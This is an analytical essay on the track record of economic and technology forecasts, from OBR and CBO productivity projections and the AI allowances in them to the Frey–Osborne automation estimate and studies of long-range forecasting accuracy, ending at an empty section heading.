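The oldest projection came closest on both inflation and borrowing, but it was not the best forecast. It underestimated spending by £216 billion and tax receipts by £180 billion, and these errors mostly canceled out in the borrowing figure. Its inflation figure for the final year was nearly right, but it put the total rise in prices over the whole period at 7.7 percent, when the actual rise was 23.8 percent.

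The OBR's attempt to check one assumption in isolation was less conclusive. Some economists had argued that it underestimates how much demand rises when the government spends more. In October 2024 it forecast growth of 2.0 percent for 2025, including a boost from a large spending package, but actual growth was 1.4 percent. The OBR concluded that it had probably not underestimated the boost. But it also listed US trade policy, energy prices and a shutdown at Jaguar Land Rover as possible reasons for the weak growth, and acknowledged that it could not be definitive without a counterfactual.

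### Replacing the March 2020 forecast

The OBR published its official five-year-ahead forecast for 2024–25 in March 2020, shortly before the first UK lockdown. In its June 2026 report, the OBR chose to assess forecasting at that horizon mainly using its July 2020 central scenario. It acknowledges that the scenario was not an official forecast and gives the comparison with the March forecast in supplementary tables.

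The OBR evaluates its July scenarios rather than its March forecast because it considers them a more meaningful test. The March forecast failed because of the pandemic, so a long analysis of it would add little. The July scenarios tested the OBR's judgment of how much lasting damage the pandemic would do. Real GDP mostly ran between the central and optimistic scenarios, which suggests that the OBR was a little too pessimistic.

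Replacing the March forecast with the July 2020 scenario also makes the test easier. By July the OBR knew about the largest shock of the period, and it chose the scenario as its main comparison after the results were in. The government had used the March forecast to set its budget, so the accuracy of that forecast is what mattered to the people relying on it. Unforeseen shocks are a normal part of five-year forecasting, so if a forecaster drops the forecasts that shocks ruined, any range based on the remaining errors will be too narrow. CBO kept its pre-pandemic forecasts in its averages and listed the pandemic as one source of error.

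The scenarios also left out the risk that mattered most. All three used the same path for inflation, so none allowed for prices rising three times as fast as expected. The OBR was right to study the scenarios, but it should have kept the March 2020 forecast next to them in the main tables.

### The OBR's productivity forecasts

The OBR has been too optimistic about productivity growth for most of its existence. A chart in the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *OBR successive forecasts for productivity growth and out-turn* (2025) shows that actual growth has usually been lower than forecast. The OBR acknowledges this in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*, and reports that over ten years it lowered its assumption for medium-term growth from around 2.2 percent a year to 1¼ percent.

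The higher figure was close to the rate before the financial crisis. Soft Machines' *Why productivity growth is important* (2025), a blog post that fits two straight trends to the official data, puts UK productivity growth at 2.1 percent a year until early 2005 and 0.48 percent a year after that. A forecast of 2.2 percent annual growth for five years would overestimate the level of productivity by nearly 9 percent if actual growth were 0.48 percent a year.

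The OBR made its largest correction in November 2017, when it cut its forecast of trend productivity growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year. It then left that judgment largely unchanged for eight years (Christensen and Thwaites, *Trend setters*, 2025). In November 2025 it cut the forecast again, to 0.7 percent in 2026, rising to 1.0 percent in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*). Mainly because of this cut, it lowered its forecast of average GDP growth by 0.3 percentage points, to 1.5 percent (OBR, *Economic and fiscal outlook*, 2025).

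#### How fast the office could have learned

Yearly reviews exposed the misses, but the full correction took about fifteen years. Part of the delay is reasonable. If annual UK productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as assumed earlier for the US, a gap of 1.7 points between the assumed and actual trends takes about three years to reach two standard errors and six years to detect with 80 percent power. The OBR began forecasting in 2010, so it could have made the first large cut a few years before 2017. But growth is often weak after a deep recession and then recovers, and in 2013 nobody could rule out such a recovery.

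The second delay is easier to defend statistically, because smaller errors take longer to detect. After the assumption had come down to about 1¼ percent, the remaining gap was less than 0.8 points, which takes about 15 years to reach two standard errors. The eight years after 2017 also included a pandemic and an energy crisis.

A forecaster can revise an assumption before its misses are statistically significant. If the OBR had moved its assumption halfway toward the average of the past decade every five years, a trend of 0.48 percent would have taken it from 2.2 percent to about 1.3 in 2015 and 0.9 in 2020, several years before the OBR reached a similar figure by judgment. This rule has the benefit of hindsight and would have lagged behind a real recovery, but it would have adjusted the assumption automatically after repeated misses.

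Leaving the decision to judgment also exposes the office to pressure. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (October 2026) estimates that borrowing could be up to £40 billion higher if productivity grows by half a point a year less than forecast, and the government is on course to meet its main budget target with only £15 billion to spare. A news story on Magzter quotes a Labour insider complaining that cutting the forecast earlier, for example in 2023, might have ruled out the previous government's pre-election tax cuts.

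Others thought the 2025 cut came too soon. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, called a downgrade premature in *Navigating in the fog*. Economists at Pantheon Macroeconomics, quoted in City AM's *OBR risks being 'unreasonably pessimistic' as Reeves set to be given leeway*, pointed to problems with the survey that measures employment. Using payroll data instead, they calculated that productivity had grown by 2.1 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2025. One good year is weak evidence about a trend, but the doubts about the employment data were a fair reason for caution. In October 2026 the OBR found that recent GDP growth had been stronger than it expected. It treated the gain as lasting and raised its estimate of how much the economy can produce now, but left its forecast of medium-term TFP growth unchanged.

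*Make the OBR boring again*, a comment piece in City AM, says that weak British productivity repeatedly surprised the Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD as well as the OBR, but that the OBR tended to be among the most optimistic.

The office learned much faster from its inflation errors. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices in 2022, the OBR underestimated how much they would push up wages and other prices. It has since changed that assumption and some of its inflation equations. The errors were large, appeared within two years and had a cause the OBR could trace. A wrong productivity trend adds only a little to the error each year, and forecasters can nearly always attribute it to a recent shock.

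### AI in the official forecasts

Both offices now include AI in their forecasts. CBO first adjusted its productivity forecast for AI in February 2026, in a baseline that runs to 2036. *Forecasting productivity* (OBR Briefing Paper 9, 2025) sets out the OBR's approach. According to Resultsense (2025), a business website, the OBR assumes that AI will add 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth by 2030. If so, AI would provide a fifth of the 1.0 percent growth the OBR expects that year, and could account for most of the rise from 0.7 percent in 2026.

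The totals can be checked once the forecast periods end. CBO's five-year average for 2026–2030 can be scored in 2031, and its whole projection in early 2037. If the OBR keeps to its present timetable, it will review its November 2025 forecast for 2030–31 in mid-2032.

Neither review will show whether the allowance for AI was right. Assuming the same variation as before, an effect of 0.2 percentage points a year would take about 225 years to reach two standard errors. CBO could score its baseline with and without the AI adjustment, but if the adjustment is small, which version scores better will depend mostly on the direction of the other errors. For instance, if CBO's growth forecast was too low for unrelated reasons, a small upward adjustment for AI would improve the score.

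If budget offices published the adoption rates and cost savings they assume for each year, the AI part of their forecasts could be checked against surveys of firms.

CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so a small allowance for AI doesn't necessarily mean that CBO dismissed the chance of a boom. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance, and a possibility that unlikely hardly moves the middle of the range, however large its effects would be. If an AI boom arrived, CBO's central forecast could be far too low even if CBO had judged the odds correctly. Its published range would be a better guide to whether it had taken the possibility seriously.

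AllMind AI, a market-news site, reports that the OBR expects AI to add up to 0.8 points over the next decade, mostly after the five years its forecast covers. If that is accurate, the OBR's yearly review will never cover the period when the office expects most of the gain.

### Why neither office scores ten-year forecasts

The OBR's main economic forecast stops after five years, as do the IMF forecasts it uses for international comparison, so routine checks of these forecasts can't test their accuracy ten years ahead. The OBR also publishes fifty-year projections of the public finances, but OBR (2026) describes them as "not forecasts" and as illustrations of long-term pressures. The projections show what would happen under stated policies, which the OBR expects governments to change before the pressures become unsustainable.

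Since 1992, each CBO forecast has covered eleven years, including the year of publication. CBO says it doesn't compare forecasts over more than five years because some of the data are missing. Its forecasts before 1992 covered only six years, and the Blue Chip consensus covers seven.

These gaps prevent a ten-year comparison with Blue Chip, but CBO could still score its forecasts against a simple rule, such as growth continuing at its past average. The periods covered by the 24 forecasts from 1992 to 2015 had all ended by the end of 2025, although at most three of those periods are separate, such as those beginning in 1992, 2003 and 2014. Three outcomes are too few to measure calibration, but they would be enough to show a large and persistent bias. The forecasts from 1997 and 2001, around the computer boom, are especially useful for judging how well economists recognize the effects of a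 new technology.

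## How forecasts about computers and automation turned out

Computers are the most recent general-purpose technology whose long-run forecasts can be checked against what happened. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a *New York Times* book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists named this the Solow paradox, and it lasted for most of another decade. Output per hour in US private business outside farming grew by only about 1.6 percent a year from 1987 to 1995, although firms kept buying computers.

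Two explanations from those years had different implications for the future. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electric motors took about forty years to raise factory productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories around them. If computers followed the same pattern, the gains were still to come. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in 1994 that there was hardly a puzzle, since computers made up only about 2 percent of the capital stock and could not yet add much to growth.

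David gave no date for the payoff, and official forecasters did not expect it soon. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office projected that productivity would grow 1.15 percent a year over the next ten years. By January 2001 it had raised its ten-year projection to 2.7 percent a year.

### The forecasts beside the outcomes

The table compares these projections and three later forecasts with what happened. In a 2008 paper looking back at the computer boom, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh forecast productivity growth of 2.4 percent a year for the following decade. Gordon (2010), in *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, forecast growth from 2007 to 2027. Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, made a more pessimistic forecast for the 25 to 40 years after 2007. The last column shows a benchmark forecast, which assumes that growth will continue at its average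 over the ten years before the forecast period. All figures are percent a year.

| Forecast | Quantity | Years checked | Forecast | Outcome | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, January 1997 | Productivity | 1996–2006 | 1.15 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| CBO, January 2001 | Productivity | 2000–2010 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2008 | Productivity | 2006–2016 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Gordon, 2010 | Productivity | 2007–2025 (open until 2027) | 2.05 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
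| Gordon, 2010 | GDP per head | 2007–2025 (open until 2027) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Gordon, 2014 | Productivity, whole economy | 2007–2025 (open until 2032–2047) | 1.3 | About 1.4 | – |
| Gordon, 2014 | GDP per head | 2007–2025 (open until 2032–2047) | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The productivity outcomes come from the December 2025 version of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, which runs from 1987 to 2024. Because the series starts in 1987, the benchmark for the first row averages nine years instead of ten. For 2025, the table adds the 2.2 percent growth reported in the bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). As a cross-check, the bureau's *Private Business Sector*, a March 2026 index that includes farms and runs to 2025, also shows growth of 1.8 percent a year since 2007.

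GDP per head is the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* (April 2026 vintage) divided by the bureau's *Population* (February 2026 vintage). Figures to 2024 from the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States* give nearly the same growth rate.

The figure for actual growth in the whole economy, about 1.4 percent a year, is a rough estimate. It comes from subtracting 0.35 points from 1.8 percent, because Gordon expected in 2010 that productivity would grow that much more slowly in the whole economy than in private nonfarm business. The comparison is also imperfect for Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh's forecast, because they counted the services of housing and of durable goods such as cars as output.

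Across the four forecasts of private nonfarm productivity growth, the forecasters missed by about 0.8 percentage points on average, and the benchmark missed by 1.1. Only CBO's 1997 forecast did worse than the benchmark. But a constant forecast of 2.1 percent, the average since 1947, would have missed by only 0.6 points. Choosing that number benefits from hindsight, because in 1997 growth had been slow for more than twenty years and few economists expected it to return to the postwar average.

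The four forecasts also provide fewer than four independent tests, because their windows overlap. CBO's two windows share six years, and the windows of the two later forecasts share nine. Together, the four cover two events, an acceleration in the mid-1990s and a slowdown about ten years later. CBO missed the acceleration in its 1997 forecast, and Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh missed the slowdown in theirs in 2008. The other two forecasts, CBO's in 2001 and Gordon's in 2010, were published after several years of the new conditions.

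### Right for the stated reason, or lucky

CBO's 1997 projection of productivity growth was 1.8 points too low, partly because of flawed data. According to today's figures, productivity had been growing by 1.6 percent a year, so CBO projected growth about 0.5 points below the recent average. It could not have known this, because its figures for 1996 were much too low and the national accounts did not yet count most software as investment. The remaining 1.3 points came from the acceleration in productivity growth. Ordinary variation is unlikely to explain this, since 1.3 points is nearly three times the standard error of 0.47 points for a ten-year average.

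The 2001 projection was almost exactly right. Beginning in January 2000, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) included a special adjustment in its estimate of potential TFP (TFP with the ups and downs of the business cycle removed) to help explain the surge of the late 1990s. CBO's *Computer Technology and Productivity Growth* (2002) describes the cause of that surge. From the mid-1990s, computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell faster than before, and firms responded by buying more computers. Productivity grew much faster in the computer industry than in most other industries, so as the computer industry's share of the economy rose, average productivity growth rose too.

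If total factor productivity (TFP) in the computer industry grows by 20 percent a year and the industry makes up 1 percent of the economy, it adds 0.2 percentage points to national TFP growth. If its share doubles, it adds 0.4 points, even if no other industry becomes more efficient. After removing the effects of changes in statistical methods, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) attributed all of the 1996–2001 acceleration in potential TFP to advances in making computers.

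In David's account, productivity rises when the firms that use a technology reorganize around it. If CBO was right about the late 1990s, David correctly predicted a boom, but its first years had a different cause from the one he described.

CBO's explanation fits the next ten years less well. Investment in information technology slumped after 2000, and Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh found that the technology contributed less to growth afterward, while productivity gains elsewhere in the economy contributed more. The recession also raised the decade's average. Productivity grew by 1.6 percent a year from 2004 to 2008, but by nearly 4 percent a year in 2009 and 2010 as firms cut hours faster than output. If it had kept growing by 1.6 percent in those two years, the ten-year average would have been 2.4 percent and CBO's projection would have been 0.3 percentage points too high.

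An error of that size would still be small. Growth varies enough that even a forecaster who knew the true trend would come within 0.1 percentage points of a ten-year average only about one time in six. CBO sensibly judged that most of the acceleration would last, but the closeness of the match was luck. The choice of years also matters, since growth was 2.5 percent when measured from 2001 to 2011 instead of 2000 to 2010.

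CBO was much less accurate about the growth of the whole economy. In November 2000 the St. Louis Fed reported that CBO expected potential GDP, the economy's sustainable output, to grow by about 3.1 percent a year from 2001 to 2010. The bank thought some readers might be disappointed and find the projections too pessimistic, since CBO assumed that productivity growth would stop accelerating and that the labor force would grow more slowly. Actual GDP grew by 1.8 percent a year over that period. The recession explains only part of the shortfall, because GDP grew by just 2.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2007. Productivity grew by 2.7 percent a year in those seven years, but hours worked in private nonfarm business grew by only 0.1 percent a year. So a budget office could have forecast productivity perfectly and still overestimated tax revenue.

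Productivity growth had already slowed to 1.7 percent a year from 2004 to 2007, before the financial crisis began. The crisis therefore may not fully explain why the forecast by Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, published as the crisis was getting worse, missed by 0.9 points. But three years of slow growth were too few to prove that the trend had changed. A three-year average has a standard error of nearly 0.9 points, so a shortfall of 0.7 points from their forecast could easily have been chance.

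The slowdown also went beyond weak investment after the crisis. Labor productivity growth fell from 2.7 percent a year in 2000–2007 to 1.5 percent in 2007–2019. A fall in TFP growth from 1.3 to 0.6 percent accounts for more than half of that decline, and slower growth in capital per hour worked accounts for almost all the rest. A forecaster who foresaw the fall in investment but not the fall in TFP growth would still have been too optimistic.

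### Gordon and the windows that are still open

The 2010 productivity forecast by Robert Gordon of Northwestern University has so far been too optimistic, even though he has a reputation as a pessimist. Productivity would have to grow by 4.7 percent in both 2026 and 2027 for the twenty-year average to reach the 2.05 percent he forecast. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 was less than half the required 4.7 percent. If productivity grows by 2.1 percent in both years, the average will be 1.8 percent, about 0.25 percentage points below his forecast.

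Gordon still did far better than the benchmark of 2.9 percent, which is based almost entirely on boom years. The average of the previous twenty years, 2.3 percent, might be a fairer comparison for a twenty-year forecast, and it shrinks his advantage from about 0.8 points to 0.2. In his 2010 paper he used evidence from the previous 7, 20 and 116 years, which kept him from giving the boom too much weight.

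By 2014 he was more pessimistic. He argued that innovation had already slowed four decades earlier, and his forecast assumed that it would continue at the slower pace. Productivity in the whole economy had grown by 1.59 percent a year over those decades. He also expected four "headwinds" to hold back living standards: an aging population, stagnating education, rising inequality and government debt. Weaker education directly reduces productivity growth, while aging reduces the hours worked per person. Inequality and debt affect how much of the growth most households receive, so they matter for his forecasts of household income but not for those of GDP per head.

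Gordon's forecast of productivity looks accurate so far, but his forecast of GDP per head was off by 0.4 points, mostly because of hours worked rather than technology. He expected GDP per head to grow 0.4 points a year more slowly than productivity because people would work fewer hours on average. From 2007 to 2025, hours worked in private nonfarm business grew by almost 0.6 percent a year and the population by 0.7 percent, so hours per person fell by only about 0.1 percent a year. Gordon had expected young and prime-age adults to keep leaving the labor force, but the share of prime-age adults in the labor force had recovered to its 2007 level by 2023.

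His forecast is hard to settle because its window could be 25 or 40 years. For it to come true over 25 years, GDP per head can't grow at all between 2025 and 2032, because it has already risen slightly more than it would have by 2032 at 0.9 percent a year. For it to come true over 40 years, GDP per head can grow by 0.6 percent a year until 2047. A reader in 2032 could reasonably say that the forecast had failed, while a defender could argue for waiting until 2047.

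Gordon forecast potential GDP starting in 2007, so he warned that actual GDP could grow by 3 percent or more a year for several years after the recession without contradicting his forecast. Growth measured from 2013, just before he published, was 1.8 percent a year, twice his figure, but much of that was recovery from the recession. Unemployment was low in both 2007 and 2025, so actual growth between those years is a reasonable stand-in for potential growth.

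Someone who knew nothing about headwinds could also have reached both of his 2014 figures by extending the latest trends. GDP per head had grown by 0.9 percent a year over the ten years to 2013, and by his own calculation productivity in the whole economy had grown by 1.33 percent a year since 2004. We therefore can't tell from the outcomes whether his theory added anything to his forecast, although it did give him a reason to think the slow growth would last.

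Gordon also proposed a test of his opponents, the "techno-optimists" who believed that innovation was accelerating. Taken literally, he wrote, their view meant that productivity should grow faster in 2013–23 than in 2003–13, and faster in 2003–13 than in 1993–2003. The results, in percent a year for private nonfarm business, are now in:

| Decades | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2003, 2003–13, 2013–23 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
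| 1994–2004, 2004–14, 2014–24 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

On the dates Gordon chose, growth slowed twice, and the optimists were wrong both times. If every period is moved one year later, the second slowdown becomes a speedup, so growth in the second and third decades is too similar to rank. The drop after the first decade is clear on either set of dates and is evidence against forecasts of steady acceleration. It is weaker evidence against any optimist who had predicted a J-curve and given a date for the upturn.

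Of these forecasters, Gordon has the best claim to have been right for the reason he gave, but only about productivity. He said the gains from the internet and related inventions had been a temporary burst, and productivity growth did stay well below its rate in the boom years. That result is provisional, because his forecast of 1.3 percent productivity growth for the whole economy will look too low if the faster growth since 2019 lasts into the 2030s.

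### What the 47 percent claimed

In the best-known forecast about automation and jobs, "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerization. Newspapers around the world reported this as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

Frey and Osborne first worked with machine learning researchers to read descriptions of the tasks in 70 occupations and judge whether the best computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in each one, given enough data. They then trained an algorithm on those judgments. It used nine measures of what each job requires, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations in their data could be automated. The estimate was 99 percent for telemarketers, 94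 percent for accountants and about 1 percent for registered nurses.

The 47 percent is the share of workers in occupations with a more than 70 percent probability of being automatable. Another 19 percent worked in occupations between 30 and 70 percent, and 33 percent in occupations below 30 percent. The 47 percent is therefore not the expected share of jobs that will be automated, or even of jobs that could be. If the average probabilities in the three groups were, for example, 90, 50 and 10 percent, the expected share of jobs that could be automated would be about 55 percent. The 47 percent would also change with a cutoff of 60 or 80 percent.

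Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs could be automated. They wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many would be, since that also depends on wages, regulation and public resistance. They did not count the new jobs that technology might create. Their horizon was an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two".

But Frey and Osborne also made a stronger claim. They suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with computers likely to replace workers in the highest-scoring occupations relatively soon. Readers therefore had some basis for treating the probabilities as a forecast of the order in which jobs would be lost.

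Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn soon questioned the method in "The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries" (2016), using a survey of what individual workers do. Two bookkeepers can have the same job title, but one may spend half the day talking to clients, which is harder to automate. Allowing for such differences, the three researchers put only 9 percent of US jobs at high risk. However, both 47 and 9 percent are estimates of technical potential rather than measurements of what happened to jobs.

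### Risk scores and actual employment

US payroll employment rose from about 136 million in 2013 to about 156 million in 2023, so the newspaper version of the forecast was wrong, at least for the first decade. The increase is little evidence for or against the scores, because total employment could grow while the occupations with high scores shrank.

Researchers can test the scores better by comparing occupations. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez did this for 21 countries in an OECD paper, "What Happened to Jobs at High Risk of Automation?" (2021). They used a later set of risk scores, which other OECD researchers had built partly on Frey and Osborne's original judgments. From 2012 to 2019, employment grew in both groups of occupations, but by only 6 percent in those at high risk, compared with 18 percent in those at low risk. Higher risk scores were therefore associated with slower job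 growth across occupations. However, countries with a higher average risk in 2012 did not lose jobs and tended to have faster employment growth.

The difference between 6 and 18 percent still has to be compared with what earlier trends would have predicted. Many high-scoring jobs involve routine clerical or factory work, which had been declining as a share of employment for decades. Suppose the number of clerks in a country fell by 1 percent a year from 2003 to 2013 and continued to fall at the same rate until 2023. A high risk score would have correctly predicted the decline after 2013, but so would assuming that the trend of the previous ten years would continue. We could tell that the score had added something only if the decline had sped up.

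Michael Handel compared the recent and earlier growth of occupations that writers on AI and robotics had named as threatened in "Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation" (2022), written for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. He found little support for a general acceleration in job losses. His data ended before the release of ChatGPT, so they can be used to check claims about the technology of the 2010s but not about today's AI.

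The record for individual occupations is mixed. "The Future of Employment" (2013) estimated a 99 percent probability that telemarketers' jobs could be automated, and the number of telemarketers in the US has fallen sharply since then. The estimate for accountants and auditors was 94 percent, but their number has grown. Neither case is strong evidence for or against the estimates, since a law against unwanted calls can also eliminate telemarketing jobs, and demand for accounting can grow while software does more of the work.

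### Whether employment is a fair test

In a 2018 article for the Oxford Martin School, "Automation and the Future of Work – Understanding the Numbers", Frey and Osborne replied that people had misread their estimate. They wrote that it described how exposed jobs were to automation and did not predict mass unemployment. On this view, growth in an occupation with a high score is not evidence against the estimate, because employers may have had good reasons not to use a technology that could do the work.

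Bank tellers show that judging automation by employment alone can miss most of it. The economist James Bessen found that, as cash machines spread, the average urban bank branch in the US went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 percent. These figures imply that the total number of urban tellers fell by about 7 percent, although machines and other changes had cut the number of tellers per branch by 35 percent.

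Critics can answer that this defense makes the scores very hard to refute, because whenever a job survives, defenders can say that the employer chose not to automate it. The paper also suggested a timeline, which gives readers a reason to compare the scores with later employment. Governments and companies cited the 47 percent figure because they cared about job losses, so a measure of exposure that did not help predict losses would be of little use to them.

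The two sides are using different tests. Employment is a fair test of the timeline if the judge compares each occupation with its earlier trend. To test the central claim, that machines could do these jobs, the judge has to assess what machines can do. In 2033, when the two decades are over, a panel could take the same task descriptions and decide for each of the 702 occupations whether any existing system can do all of the tasks, at any cost. The panel could then calculate a Brier score for the probabilities. For example, if accountants turn out not to be automatable, their 94 percent probability would add a squared error of 0.88. The panel should include people who did not make the original judgments, because the algorithm's only information about automation came from those 70 labels, and it would have repeated any mistakes in them.

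Such a panel would also have to examine the jobs that Frey and Osborne scored as unlikely to be automated. They had assumed that creative and social work would be hard to automate, but in "Generative AI and the Future of Work" (2024) they concluded that AI had made progress on both, especially where people deal with each other remotely. A check that looked only at the 47 percent of jobs rated high-risk would miss errors of this kind.

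## What studies of long-range forecasts have found

So few forecasts of how computers and automation would affect the economy have reached their target dates that they can't show how well anyone can predict ten or more years ahead. Researchers have therefore checked how many forecasts came true in larger collections on other subjects, from weapons to the price of solar panels.

Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) reviewed this evidence for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that makes long-range forecasts about its own work. He mainly found that old forecasts are hard to learn from because of how people made and recorded them.

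### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't define "reliable". Another forecast from that year was for a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It would have come true much earlier if "wide access" means access for thousands of people than if it means billions. By contrast, anyone can check a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual number was a little over 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 3 percent too high.

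Even a precise forecast may have no matching data. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser found two sources for the actual number that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and older.

Muehlhauser also found that forecasters usually said nothing about their confidence or used words such as "likely", which mean very different things to different people. Without probabilities, their calibration is hard to judge. If half of a person's predictions come true, she is well calibrated if she gave each a 50 percent chance, but severely overconfident if she gave each 90 percent.

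Forecasters can also easily get a high success rate by predicting obvious things, and he rarely found a simple benchmark to compare the forecasts with. Growth forecasts are easier to judge because past growth rates provide a benchmark even if the forecaster never mentioned one.

Forecasters had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range studies went back to check whether the forecasts were right. A poor record might therefore reflect a lack of effort rather than a limit on how far ahead people could have forecast.

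### Novelists, futurists and military planners

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, read the record more favorably in his 2022 essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. For the essay, he had the research firm Arb score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, which avoided selecting people who had become famous for being right. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and scored predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to.

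| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Share correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44 percent | 48 percent (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47 percent | 58 percent (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32 percent | 6 percent (1 of 17) |

The table leaves out 69 predictions that Arb found ambiguous. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

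Karnofsky argues that someone who gets about half of such predictions right is not guessing blindly, because a detailed prediction can fail in many ways and come true in only a few. He adds that the three writers put in very little effort compared with people who forecast AI today, so he sees no reason to dismiss AI forecasts just because they are long-range.

The scores are less reliable than they look. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the forecaster's dated predictions. The people who rated difficulty also knew how things had turned out, which could have changed how obvious a prediction seemed to them. Only six of Asimov's predictions were about technology, difficult, clearly dated and clearly right or wrong. He got five of them right, which is impressive, but the sample is very small.

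Other futurists did worse. Karnofsky reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true about as often as they were false, but that his predictions for 2019 were false almost three times as often as they were true. The programmer Dan Luu checked predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged their record quite bad.

The highest scores are for forecasts of military technology. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions about the year 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Predictions about information technology, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technology, such as vehicles and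 guns, averaged 0.65.

An older list shows a similar gap. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. According to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communication were correct. The likely reason is that computing had been getting cheaper and better for years by 1967, so forecasters could extend that trend.

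Part of the military score comes from a lenient test. Kott and Perconti cite research by Fye and colleagues in which only 14 percent of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of 11 years or more. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would have had to come true between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti would have accepted any date up to 2020. They also counted a technology as available if it had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world. They had left out vague predictions and removed caveats such as "if research makes enough progress" from the rest.

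They also did not count important technologies that nobody on their list had predicted, though they acknowledge that such misses are as serious as false predictions.

After tracking down many old predictions, *Futurism's Track Record* reports the impression that futurists foresee what will be feasible much better than when it will arrive, and that they show little ability to predict long-term social consequences. Those weaknesses are the larger problem for an economist, because a forecast of growth or employment depends on both the timing and the consequences, and a working prototype has almost no effect on productivity.

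### Forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 that avoid several of the problems on Muehlhauser's list. Participants gave numerical probabilities that particular countries would test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. The last forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, compared specialists in each subject with well-educated generalists. The samples were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Across both years, 15 participants were proliferation specialists.

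A 2024 commentary by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports the results as the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about a country that acquired nuclear weapons has a higher probability than a randomly chosen forecast about a country that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

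| Forecasts | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear proliferation, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups (approximate) | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Specialists therefore ranked the nuclear risks better than generalists, and their lead grew with the horizon. On border changes, expertise made no significant difference.

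The curve in the name plots real cases caught against false alarms. If a government had acted whenever a specialist's five-year probability reached 30 percent, it would have caught 82 percent of the real cases and raised false alarms in 4 percent of the others. But only one country on the lists, Pakistan, became a declared nuclear power within five years of a forecast. The 82 percent is the share you would get if nine of the eleven specialists in the 1997 group were right about Pakistan. Over 25 years, only three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers: Pakistan, India and North Korea.

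#### Why slow-moving questions flatter forecasters

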